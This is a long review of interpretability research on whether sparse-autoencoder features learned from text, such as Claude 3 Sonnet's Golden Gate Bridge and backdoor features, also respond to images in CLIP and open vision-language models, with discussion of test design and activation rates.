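Removing the writing from an image is the easiest test, and it would be most useful for the keylogger advertisements that activate Anthropic's backdoor feature. A good look-alike for the Golden Gate Bridge is the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge over a wide stretch of water. The Golden Gate feature also responds weakly to text about similar bridges, so a fair test would compare how strongly it responds to a picture of the Lisbon bridge with how strongly it responds to a written description of it.

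Line drawings remove color, weather and surroundings. If the feature still activated on them, scenery would be a poor explanation for its activity. If it did not activate, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not recognize the drawings. One could check by asking the model what each drawing shows and keeping only those it identifies correctly.

None of these three tests distinguishes a shared direction from internal naming, because the model has recognised the bridge in both cases. The test with several layers matters because the two explanations differ in when the feature becomes active. That test requires a text-trained dictionary at each layer and some independent sign of when the model has settled on a name. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries all cover the middle layer. They mention preliminary results from earlier and later layers, but only as evidence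 that dictionaries there can reveal other intermediate steps of the model's computation.

*Line of Sight* (2025) comes closer to the necessary design. It uses separate dictionaries for layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of a vision-language model, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens from captioned images. However, the training data mixes image and text positions, so a feature active on both may respond to images because its dictionary was trained on them. Testing whether features learned from text alone also respond to images would require training dictionaries on the same five layers with the images left out.

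A lack of response at early layers also needs careful interpretation. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), image positions already carry organized meaning when they enter the language model, because an image encoder has processed the picture. Text tokens start with much less meaning. At early layers, the nearest neighbours of a word's vector are mostly variants of the same word rather than synonyms, and meaning builds up over later layers. A text-trained dictionary at an early layer might therefore consist largely of features for word forms, and it could fail to respond to a picture of the bridge even if the picture's vectors already identified it. If the dictionary first responds in the middle layers, the model may be naming the picture internally, or the picture may have been fully recognised on entry and the text representations may have only then reached the same level of abstraction.

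### Evidence from CLIP

Several groups have studied how pictures and text share directions in CLIP, which has one encoder for pictures and another for text. Each encoder turns its whole input into one vector, called an embedding. Training moves a picture's embedding closer to that of its caption and further from those of other captions. This makes CLIP convenient for comparing pictures and text, because every picture has a text embedding that should match it. Even so, image and text embeddings end up in separate regions of the space. This separation, known as the modality gap, is CLIP's counterpart of the offset described above.

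Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, trained dictionaries on the embeddings of about 100,000 pictures and 500,000 captions together. For each feature they computed a modality score:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images} + \text{average strength on text}}$$

Each feature is scored from 0, if it is active only on text, to 1, if it is active only on images. Most features in standard sparse autoencoders scored close to 0 or 1, so the dictionaries had split into text features and image features. The same happened with three other models that accept both kinds of input, which suggests that cross-modal features are the exception.

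But the split turned out to depend on the encoder. Costa and colleagues also built a sparse autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older method that chooses features one at a time. It finds the feature direction **d** (of length one) with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder **e**:

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{e} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e})\,\mathbf{d}$$

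The new remainder is at right angles to **d**, so whatever **d** captured no longer affects the next choice. With this encoder, many more features had scores in the middle of the range. Costa and colleagues suggest that the first steps capture what is specific to pictures or to text, which makes the shared content easier to find. If so, the early steps have much the same effect as subtracting the modality offset before encoding.

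They present this as a hypothesis, and a middling score is weaker evidence than it may seem because it compares a feature's average strength over all pictures with its average strength over all captions. A feature that was active on pictures of zebras and on captions about trains would also score about 0.5. Checking that the feature is active on both a picture and that picture's own caption would rule this out.

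Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one dictionary on image embeddings and a separate one on text embeddings, then matched features that tended to be active on the same picture-caption pairs. If a concept had one direction for both kinds of input, the cosine distance between matched features (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) would be close to zero. In CLIP and three similar models, features that matched more closely had more similar directions, but even among the best matches the distances centered on a value well above zero. In two of the paper's examples, the distance was 0.42 for baseball and 0.50 for policemen.

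A distance of 0.50 means a cosine of 0.50. In the worked example, a concept that contributes 10 in text would then contribute 5 in an image, and the feature's activation would be 3. For baseball, the cosine is 0.58 and the activation would be 3.8. A text feature could therefore respond quite reliably to a picture even though the concept's direction in images clearly differs from its direction in text.

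The same finding explains why a dictionary trained on both images and text tends to split a concept into separate image and text features. Lee and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with very sparse concepts and enough features for every direction, the best reconstruction gives each direction its own feature. If "baseball" has one direction in images and another in text, it gets two features. A single shared feature would lie halfway between the two directions and reconstruct neither exactly. When the cosine between them is 0.5, the shared feature loses a quarter of the concept's squared strength. When there are too few features for every direction, directions separated by a small angle tend to share one, whether or not they represent the same concept.

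The researchers kept the two dictionaries separate and renumbered the text features so that each had the same index as its matching image feature. They then used the feature strengths to find the right caption for a picture. The top-ranked caption was correct 16.0% of the time. It was correct 6.1% of the time with one dictionary trained on both text and images, and almost never with separate dictionaries before the renumbering. The matched features therefore share content even though they point in different directions.

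The true difference between the directions is less certain. Two dictionaries trained separately can learn somewhat different directions even from the same kind of data, so part of the measured distance may be noise. The paper also proves that a modality gap implies a difference in direction for at least one concept. But the proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, and it uses a model with no separate offset. With an offset, the gap could exist even if every concept had a single direction. The measured angles are better evidence than the proof, because the dictionaries in the experiments have biases that can absorb a constant offset.

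Lee and colleagues suggest that some concepts might align better than others partly because they are more common. CLIP's training rewards similarity between a picture and its caption, and common concepts contribute to that similarity more often, so rare ones may get too little training pressure to align. If something similar happens in Claude, a famous landmark would be a favorable case, and testing only landmarks would overstate how well features carry over from text to images.

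The closest parallel in CLIP to Claude 3 Sonnet's text-trained dictionaries is an experiment by Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on captions and another on images, then tested each on both. This type of autoencoder learns to reconstruct each embedding several times, from its few strongest features and from progressively larger sets. The table gives the share of variance that each autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

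| Training data | Unexplained on text | Unexplained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Images | 2.6% | 0.2% |

Each version did best on the kind of data it was trained on, but the text-trained version's performance dropped less on the other kind. It also had no dead features, while the image-trained version had 22. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that text is the better training data for a dictionary that has to handle both text and images. The spread around the two cross-modal averages is about as large as the averages, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

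Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features keep their meaning. About 1,200 of this dictionary's 6,144 features are active on a typical picture, while the embedding has only 768 numbers. With that many active features, a dictionary could reconstruct the embedding well from features unrelated to what the picture shows. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries used fewer than 300 active features per token, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly.

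Text-trained dictionaries can respond to images even though jointly trained dictionaries split into text and image features. A jointly trained dictionary can learn separate features for images, but a text-trained dictionary has only features learned from text, and an image will activate any whose directions are close enough to its own. A text-trained feature's response to an image therefore cannot establish that the concept has the same direction in text and images. At the cosines Lee and colleagues measured, the feature would respond whether the concept had one shared direction or two separate ones.

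### How far CLIP resembles Claude

CLIP's final output is one vector for a whole picture or caption, whereas Anthropic studied activations at single positions halfway through a language model. A picture's content may be spread over many such positions, and later layers have not yet processed it.

Training also encourages the two models to represent pictures and text together in different ways. CLIP's training compares the image and text embeddings directly, but only by their overall similarity, and each encoder has its own weights. In a vision-language model, the same layers process image and text positions and must produce words from both. If a later layer already uses the bridge direction when it comes from text, the model can answer questions about a photograph by writing to the same direction. This may favor shared directions more strongly than CLIP's training does, although a model with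 enough capacity could learn to handle pictures separately.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that in LLaVA 1.5, pictures and text for the same category shared some of their strongest features in most of the categories examined. It describes this analysis as preliminary and qualitative. Lee and colleagues tested only CLIP-type models, and list LLaVA and other models that generate text among the cases still to be studied.

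## Text-trained dictionaries tested on open vision-language models

Only Anthropic can record Claude's activations, so other researchers cannot repeat its experiment directly, but they can do something similar with open models. Many vision-language models are published language models that developers later trained to accept images, and researchers had already released text-trained dictionaries for some of those language models. Applying such a dictionary to the vision-language model's activations at image positions repeats the main step of the Claude study.

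Training on images usually changes the language model's weights, so the dictionary has to work on an altered model as well as a new kind of input. If it fails, either change could be the cause.

### Gemma features on small photographs

The closest test is in *Are SAE Features from the Base Model Still Meaningful to LLaVA?* (2024), a work-in-progress LessWrong post by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues. They used LLaVA-Gemma, an Intel model that joins a CLIP image encoder to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Each of several layers had its own dictionary of 16,384 features learned from the original Gemma 2B.

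The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. Chen and colleagues used 100 pictures from each class, and each picture filled 576 positions. They dropped every feature that occurred more than 1,000 times among the 10,000 pictures, because such features might be noise or might not have transferred. For each class, they then looked for the two features that occurred on the most pictures. The features' names are automatically generated descriptions.

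The post lists features for four classes. The table gives the most common feature at each layer and how many of 100 pictures it occurred on.

| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | A book title, *The Blue Zones* (25) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscraper | Real estate listings and office space (11) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
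| Boy | Sports teams and community organizations (17) | Interior design (52) | Cultural or traditional clothing (87) | Clothing products (89) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Weather conditions (24) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layer 0, the feature descriptions have little to do with the pictures. At layer 6, weather is a good match for clouds, but the feature is active on only a quarter of the cloud pictures. By layers 10 and 12, most descriptions fit, and the features are active on most pictures of the class. Some second-ranked features still have odd descriptions, such as skin aging for clouds (59) and storytelling for skyscrapers (62), both at layer 10.

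These counts are rough measures of sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues did not report for images, but they are less informative about specificity. If each occurrence is one picture, the marine feature at layer 10 was active on 88% of the dolphin pictures and on at most 912 of the other 9,900, or 9.2%. It clearly responds to something about dolphins, but the share of its active pictures that show dolphins could be from 8.8% to 100%, and many of the other active pictures may show whales, seals or sharks. The post also does not define an occurrence, so one weakly active patch out of 576 might count as one.

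The cutoff of 1,000 also has a drawback. CIFAR-100 has dozens of animal classes, so the cutoff would remove a feature that correctly responded to all animals but keep a meaningless one that occurred on 900 assorted pictures.

The matches are unlikely to come from the model reading the object's name in the picture, because a caption or watermark would be illegible at 32 by 32 pixels. Scenery is harder to rule out as an explanation. The second most common feature for pictures of dolphins at layer 12 is for the ocean, and water alone could activate it. In a separate layer 12 dictionary, trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, a feature for the sun ranks second for pictures of both skyscrapers and clouds, perhaps because both show the sky.

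At layer 12, the second most common feature for pictures of clouds is described as "cloud computing and infrastructure". It occurred on 89 of the 100 pictures. A photograph of the sky does not look like a data center, so the likely link is the English word "cloud". In the instruction-tuned dictionary, the most common feature for the same pictures is for the word "cloud" in various contexts, and it occurred on 80 of them. The image positions seem to carry something tied to the word by layer 12, which supports the idea that the model internally represents the name of what a picture shows.

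This result covers only one class, and Claude 3 Sonnet differed on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, where none of the top four features was for a single word. The two rankings are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues ranked features by how many pictures they occurred on, while Templeton and colleagues ranked them by strength on one picture.

### Classifying pictures from text features

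Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify a picture's class from its feature strengths. They scored it with macro F1, which combines specificity and sensitivity for each class and then averages over the classes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Precision and recall here describe the classifier's answers rather than a feature's activity. If the classifier labels 100 pictures "dolphin", 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 of the 100 pictures that really show dolphins, precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is the F1 score.

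Chen and colleagues tried layers 6, 10 and 17 and got the best results from layer 10. Summing each feature's strength over all positions, or keeping the 50 strongest activations, worked better than keeping ten or fewer. Recording only whether a feature was active worked better than using its exact strength. They report that the classifier nearly matched the model's own image encoder, which scored 0.85. LLaVA scored 0.83, and a linear probe on the activation that marks the end of the image scored 0.48.

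The comparison with the probe is not a fair test of the dictionary, because the probe used one position and the classifier used all 576. A probe on raw activations summed over all 576 positions would show whether the dictionary improved the classification.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, repeated the exercise with PaliGemma 2, a Google model based on the Gemma 2 language model. They used text-trained dictionaries from Gemma Scope without changing them. The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of 20 Indian dishes and the Oxford Flowers collection of 102 kinds of flower. They ran image-text pairs through the model and summed each feature's strength over the positions:

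$$F_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}_1) + f_i(\mathbf{x}_2) + \dots + f_i(\mathbf{x}_n)$$

Gallifant and colleagues set each sum to 1 if it was above 1, and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the class from these values. In their text experiments, they trained such a classifier on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating through five splits. Using all the features in this binary form gave the best overall performance on pictures, as it had on text. They call the results promising and the investigation preliminary.

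Neither classification result establishes that the feature named for a concept is active on pictures of it. The classifier can learn any association that holds in its training data. Consider a dictionary with three features and two classes of picture:

| Picture | "Dolphins" feature | "Recipes" feature | "Office space" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Skyscraper | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

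A classifier could label every picture correctly even if it identified dolphins by a feature described as "recipes" and skyscrapers by one described as "dolphins". Something similar could have happened at layer 0 of LLaVA-Gemma, where a feature for recipes and server deployment occurred on 30 of the dolphin pictures. If it occurred less often on other pictures, a classifier could use it to identify dolphins.

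A dictionary for Gemma may well have no feature for many of the 102 flowers. The Gemma Scope dictionaries in the study's text experiments had between about 16,000 and 131,000 features, and even Claude's dictionary of 34 million features lacked features for many London boroughs. A classifier could still tell the flowers apart by combining features for colors, shapes and unrelated topics.

Gallifant and colleagues' own results on text show that a classifier can work across languages even when the languages share few of the features most important for classification. They trained classifiers to detect toxic writing in five languages and compared the 20 most important features for each language. The overlap between two languages, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists, was often only 0.06 to 0.26, or about two to eight shared features.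 Yet a classifier trained on English scored 0.888 on Russian.

A better test would choose the dolphin feature from text alone, then measure its sensitivity and specificity on the pictures. Running the classifier on a dictionary with random weights would also help. If it did nearly as well, the score would mostly reflect information in the activations rather than the meaning of the features. The feature lists in the LessWrong post are therefore better evidence of transfer than either set of classification scores.

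### How far features rotate when a dictionary adapts

Another way to compare text and images is to adapt a text-trained dictionary to a vision-language model and measure how the dictionary's features change. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* with three open models: LLaVA-MORE (based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), PaliGemma 2, and InternVL3.5-2B (based on Alibaba's Qwen3).

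In every run, the model received both the image and the question. One run trained the dictionary only on the text positions, another only on the image positions, and a third on both. Even in the text-only run, the text positions contained information from the image, because the question comes after the image and attention carries information from the image to the text.

Batra and colleagues measured the cosine between each feature's original direction and its new one. In LLaVA-MORE, the text-only dictionaries stayed close to the originals at every layer and had the lowest reconstruction error. The dictionaries trained with image positions rotated more in early layers than in deeper ones. All the runs shared a starting point and training settings, so the difference between the dictionaries must come from the positions used in training. Their absolute closeness to the originals is less informative,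 because any dictionary that starts from the original and trains fairly briefly tends to stay near it.

This suggests that an unmodified text dictionary should describe pictures poorly in early layers and better in deeper ones. Chen and colleagues found that pattern in LLaVA-Gemma, where the descriptions began to fit the pictures around layer 10. The middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic studied, was probably a favorable place to find cross-modal features, and the result may not hold in the model's earliest layers.

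For PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues classified 96.4% of about 426,000 features as preserved and 3.4% as rotated in place. They used the text-only dictionaries for these comparisons, so the 96.4% figure describes how well the features still fit text positions after the model had learned to accept images, and is not strong evidence that they transfer to images. Some of the rotation is also noise, since about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between two training runs with different random seeds.

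Their tests with replaced images are more relevant to how features respond to pictures. They selected features from the adapted dictionaries for spatial relations, unsafe content and reading text in images. They kept the question fixed and replaced the picture with another picture, a blank grey image or random noise. The table shows how much the features' average activation changed.

| Features | Another picture | Blank image | Noise |
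|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe content | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text in images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

Every replacement image lowered the features' activation, and Batra and colleagues conclude that the features depend on the image. But with a blank image, the spatial features still kept about 92% of their activation, and those involved in reading kept 63%. Much of the activation must therefore come from the question or the mere presence of an image, rather than from what the image shows.

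In PaliGemma 2, removing the direction of one selected feature at every layer lowered accuracy on "right side of" questions by 30.6 percentage points but barely changed accuracy on general image questions. The drop was only 2.1 points in an earlier version of the model that could already process images but had not been instruction-tuned. Across ten spatial features, the later training roughly tripled the average effect. The original language model's features therefore do not fully explain the behavior, and training on visual tasks changed what they do. However, Batra and colleagues removed the directions only at text positions, so the experiment cannot show whether the same features matter at image positions.

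### Dictionaries that learned from pictures

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, by Olson, Hinck and colleagues, reports feature overlap in LLaVA 1.5. The dictionary used was trained on images, so the result can't test whether text features transfer without that training. The result also has a more serious limitation.

They trained a dictionary on middle-layer activations while LLaVA 1.5 captioned pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To compare text with images, they asked the model questions such as "What is a clock?" without a picture, and also gave it a picture of a clock and asked for a description without naming the object. They found overlap among the most active 1% of features.

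Olson and colleagues took the features for the image side of the comparison from the model's response to the picture. If the model wrote "a clock on a wall", a feature for the word "clock" would be active for both the picture and the text, even if it was never active at an image position. The overlap shows that the model uses similar features when it writes about an object shown in a picture and one mentioned only in text. It is not evidence that a feature at an image position responds to the object.

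In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues examined image positions in LLaVA-Next 7B, which joins a CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features, and on average only five were active at a time. To identify cross-modal features, the researchers showed human raters text and images that activated a feature at different strengths. The raters described the text and the images separately, then judged whether their descriptions matched.

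The share of features that passed this test rose from layer 8 to layer 24. The share of single neurons that passed also rose, so the trend does not depend on the sparse autoencoder. The trend is consistent with the rotation results from LLaVA-MORE, although the models and methods were different.

The dictionaries worked much better on pictures than on unfamiliar text. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the activations at image positions with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's accuracy on three sets of visual questions fell only slightly. When they replaced the activations at every position, accuracy dropped almost to chance and the answers became incoherent. They suggest this happened because the dictionary was trained on captions but tested on multiple-choice questions. If so, a change in text style was enough to break the reconstruction, which makes a text dictionary's success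 on pictures more surprising.

### Editing LLaVA-Next's image positions

Rajaram and colleagues also tested whether directions at image positions affect what the model writes. They averaged the activations for two ImageNet classes and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{target class}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{original class}}$$

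They added a multiple of **v** at every image position of a picture from the original class and asked the model about it. GPT-4o mini scored the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target class. Its scores correlated strongly with those of human raters.

As the researchers steered a picture of a chicken towards pizza, the model's caption changed from a live bird to a roast chicken and then to a pizza. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards pizza, the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. When they activated a dictionary feature for water at every image position in a picture of a cannon on dry land, the model described a water-filled moat around the cannon.

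A combination of only 20 of the dictionary's features also worked about as well as the full steering vector. Features with positive weights tended to be active on pictures of the target class, and those with negative weights on pictures of the original class.

However, directions taken from text did no better at image positions than a random vector. Rajaram and colleagues tried both the vectors that the model uses to produce the class names as output words and the activations it computes when it reads those names.

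This is the strongest evidence here against a single direction that the model uses in the same way for text and images, though it does not rule one out in every model. A class name alone may give a poor estimate of a concept's direction, especially if the name is ambiguous or splits into several tokens. A feature from a text-trained dictionary might work better because it draws on many passages, but Rajaram and colleagues did not test one.

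They attribute this to layer depth. Steering was most effective in early to middle layers and weakened later. Setting all image positions to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. By then, the text positions seem to have already received the image information used in the description. Coherence is an imperfect measure, since a fluent description of the wrong object could also score well, but the decline in steering supports the same conclusion.

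If this explanation is right, features at image positions become easier to match with text in the same layers where the model relies less and less on those positions. A text-trained feature could then identify a picture correctly in a late layer without affecting the answer. An edit would have more influence in an early layer, but the feature might not match the direction the model uses for the picture there.

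### Newer models

Several 2026 papers on newer vision-language models train new dictionaries on those models instead of testing ones learned from text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trains dictionaries of 6,144 features at layer 26 of 35 in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. It uses only activations at image positions, with 280 positions per picture and no text prompt. These dictionaries indicate which features the pictures themselves support, so they could serve as a comparison for a text-trained dictionary at the same layer.

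*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 21 of 36 in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. The dictionary was trained on activations from a synthetic dataset. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) studies Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, but its dictionaries cover the image encoders, which process pictures before they reach the language model.

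The choice of image encoder may also matter. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pairs three encoders with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. With CLIP, an average of about five visual tokens per image had the strongest activations across the layers, compared with about eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2, which both learned from images without captions. The paper interprets the higher numbers as more active concepts per image. Anthropic has not disclosed Claude's image encoder, so a result from a model that uses CLIP may not carry over in detail.

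Researchers could use Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to repeat the Claude experiment on Gemma 3, a more recent model. They could select features by their text examples, test them on a random sample of pictures, and compare several layers.

### What the open models add to the Claude result

The studies differ most in what their dictionaries learned from and which positions they examined.

| Study | Model | Dictionary learned from | Positions examined |
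|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-Gemma | Text | Image positions |
| Gallifant and colleagues | PaliGemma 2 | Text | Image-text pairs |
| Batra and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2, InternVL3.5 | Text, then image-question pairs | Mainly text after a picture |
| Olson and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | Activations during captioning | The model's responses |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-Next | Captioned images | Image and text positions |

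Chen and colleagues reproduce the basic finding that features learned only from text respond to matching pictures, here in the middle layers of another model. Like Anthropic, they had to filter out features that were active on too many pictures. Their counts cover 100 pictures per class, whereas Templeton and colleagues showed hand-picked examples. But they tested only four classes of pictures on one small model, with dictionaries about 2,000 times smaller than the largest one used for Claude.

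None of these experiments tests a feature for a particular object, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on pictures of similar objects, or tests whether a text-trained feature for software backdoors responds to pictures of hidden cameras. The unsafe-content features that Batra and colleagues found in PaliGemma 2 cannot substitute for these tests, because those features came from dictionaries adapted to image-question pairs. The edits to LLaVA-Next show that directions at image positions can change a caption, but the directions that worked came from pictures or from a dictionary trained on pictures.

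## How often features respond to both text and images

Templeton and colleagues write that many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in text and images, but they give no rate. The text of their paper identifies nine features by number as active on images: those for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions, transit, unsafe code, and backdoors, plus the three that ranked behind the bridge feature on a photograph of the bridge. Three of the nine come from the smallest dictionary. The other six come from the largest, which has about 12 million live features, so the text identifies about one in every two million of that dictionary's live features as active on images.

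The true number is surely higher, because the team never tried to count them. But "many" is compatible with almost any rate. If only one feature in a thousand responded to pictures of its concept, the largest dictionary would still have about 12,000 such features.

*Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of a public demonstration of the bridge feature, mentions millions of concepts that activate when the model "reads relevant text or sees relevant images". Because of the "or", this would be true even if nearly all of them responded only to text. The millions refer to the number of features in the dictionary, not the number tested on images.

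### Three different rates

The question "how often?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can be very different.

| Rate | Definition | What Templeton and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | The share of live features that are ever active on a matching image | Nine examples |
| Image sensitivity | The share of images of a concept on which its feature is active | No measurement |
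| Relevance | The share of the features active on an image that fit its content | The top four features on one photograph, after a filter |

A dictionary of 1,000 features might have only ten that respond to pictures of their concepts, with each of the ten active on 95 out of 100 such pictures. Prevalence would be 1%, and image sensitivity for those ten would be 95%. If a picture of a bridge activates the bridge feature and 40 unrelated features, relevance is 1 in 41, or about 2%. In another dictionary of the same size, 900 features might each be active on one matching picture in 100. Prevalence would be 90%, but no single feature would be much use for recognising its concept in pictures.

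Measured prevalence also depends on how many pictures are tested. A feature that is active on 1% of matching pictures has a 63% chance of being active on at least one of 100 such pictures, and a 99.3% chance with 500. A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of pictures tested and the number on which a feature must be active to count.

The Claude results provide less information about relevance than about the other rates. All four reported features fit the photograph of the bridge. However, if one position in the picture activates 300 features, roughly the upper limit for text, those four are just over 1% of them. The filter had also removed features that are active on many pictures regardless of content.

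Published results from other models mix different kinds of rates. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports overlap between text and images for nearly all the classes it examined, but this is a share of classes, not features. The LLaVA-Gemma counts, such as 88 of 100 dolphin pictures, are for the most common features in each class, so they overstate how often a typical feature would respond.

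*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) defines its rates more carefully. A language model tries to summarise the images that activate a feature and, separately, the text that activates it. The identification rate is the share of features with a clear summary of at least one kind. The multi-modal rate counts features with clear summaries of both kinds, and the consistency rate is the share of those features whose two summaries score above zero for consistency. The paper's own method has an identification rate above 97% at every layer. That figure includes features with only a text summary, so it doesn't measure how many features respond to both text and images.

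A model may still connect pictures with text even if few of its features respond to both. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that most features in a joint image-text space belong to either images or text. It also found that some image features and text features have similar directions and respond to matching pictures and captions. The paper calls these pairs bridges, and they often link several image features to several text features. In Claude, a photograph might likewise reliably activate a feature whose text examples have a related but different subject, and a count of only exact matches would miss that connection.

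The choice of dictionary also affects the rate. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that a different type of autoencoder learned many more features active on both images and text from the same embeddings. Any figure for Claude 3 Sonnet would therefore depend on both the model and the dictionary used.

### Sensitivity on text

It helps to know how often text about brains activates the brain sciences feature before asking the same about pictures. Anthropic tried to measure the rate for text in July 2024, two months after the main paper, in an informal update that it asked readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

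For each of the four features that the main paper had examined most closely, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant the feature's concept was to each one. They then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in the snippets with high ratings. This method avoids the difficulty of writing unbiased test passages, because Claude only has to recognise the concept in existing text. Different versions of Claude gave similar ratings, and spot checks by people supported them.

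The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the sample to test. The other three features were mostly inactive on snippets about their concepts, including highly relevant ones:

- The brain sciences feature was inactive on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to regrow in the central nervous system.
- The transit feature was inactive on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines.
- The tourist attractions feature was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat.

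The researchers also counted how many snippets rated 9 or 10 each feature in the dictionary was active on. The three features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, far below the most sensitive. A different feature, 1M/11480, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, was active on every tourist attraction snippet rated 9 or 10. For brain sciences, the most sensitive feature seemed to concern experimental methods in studies of people, a different subject that often occurs in the same text. For transit, the researchers could not interpret the most sensitive feature.

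Several features may together represent a broad concept. Anthropic found a feature that tends to be active very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature is inactive. Different groups of snippets also activated different groups of features. But even together, the features the researchers could interpret did not account for all the clear instances of a concept.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got more encouraging results with a different method. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, with no description of the feature, and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million and kept 2,061, excluding those that activated too rarely or stopped activating when the passages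 were shortened.

Most of the 2,061 features scored well, but some with clear meanings had low sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitations do not explain the low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, which is a concern for a dictionary as large as Claude's.

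The two studies differ mainly in where they got their test passages. Anthropic started with a label, such as "transit infrastructure", and looked for text that fit it, so an overly broad label makes the feature look insensitive. Tian and colleagues started from the feature's own examples, so they tested it on a narrower range of text. They also excluded almost four-fifths of their sample, which may favour simpler features.

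A feature's image sensitivity is most informative when compared with its text sensitivity. Photographs chosen to fit the label "tourist attractions" might include Angkor Wat. The feature was inactive on a written description of the temple, so if it were also inactive on the photograph, that would not show a failure to carry over from text to images. A feature that is active on 30% of matching passages and 25% of matching pictures has carried over well, even though it is not very sensitive to either.

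### What a search for images can establish

A search for the images that most activate a feature can turn up a match by luck. Suppose that a feature has no real connection with pictures, but that each unrelated picture has a probability of 0.001 of activating it. The chance of at least one hit in a search of *N* pictures is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

The chance of at least one hit is 9.5% with 100 images, 63.2% with 1,000, and 99.3% with 5,000. A search of 5,000 images would find five hits on average. Finding an image that activates a feature is therefore very weak evidence if the researchers had a large collection to search.

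A picture that activates a feature by chance will mislead people only if it also seems to fit the feature's name. If 20 of the 5,000 pictures show the Golden Gate Bridge, the chance that at least one of them activates the feature by accident is only 2%. For a broader concept, such as something concealed or deceptive, people might accept 500 of the pictures as examples, which would raise the chance to 39%. An example found by searching is therefore more convincing for a particular landmark than for the backdoor feature, whose name was not chosen with hidden cameras in mind.

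These probabilities are illustrative. Templeton and colleagues do not give the size of their hand-curated collection, and accidental activations are probably weaker than the strong ones they chose to display. Accidents are also unlikely to be independent, because similar pictures tend to activate the same features. But a team that searches many features and publishes the best results has many more chances to find a lucky match. If 1,000 unrelated features each had a 2% chance of a lucky match, about 20 would have one.

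The bridge feature's top rank on the photograph of the bridge is much harder to explain this way, because the team started with the picture and had already named the feature from its text examples. If all 12 million live features were equally likely to rank first, the bridge feature would do so by accident once in 12 million tries.

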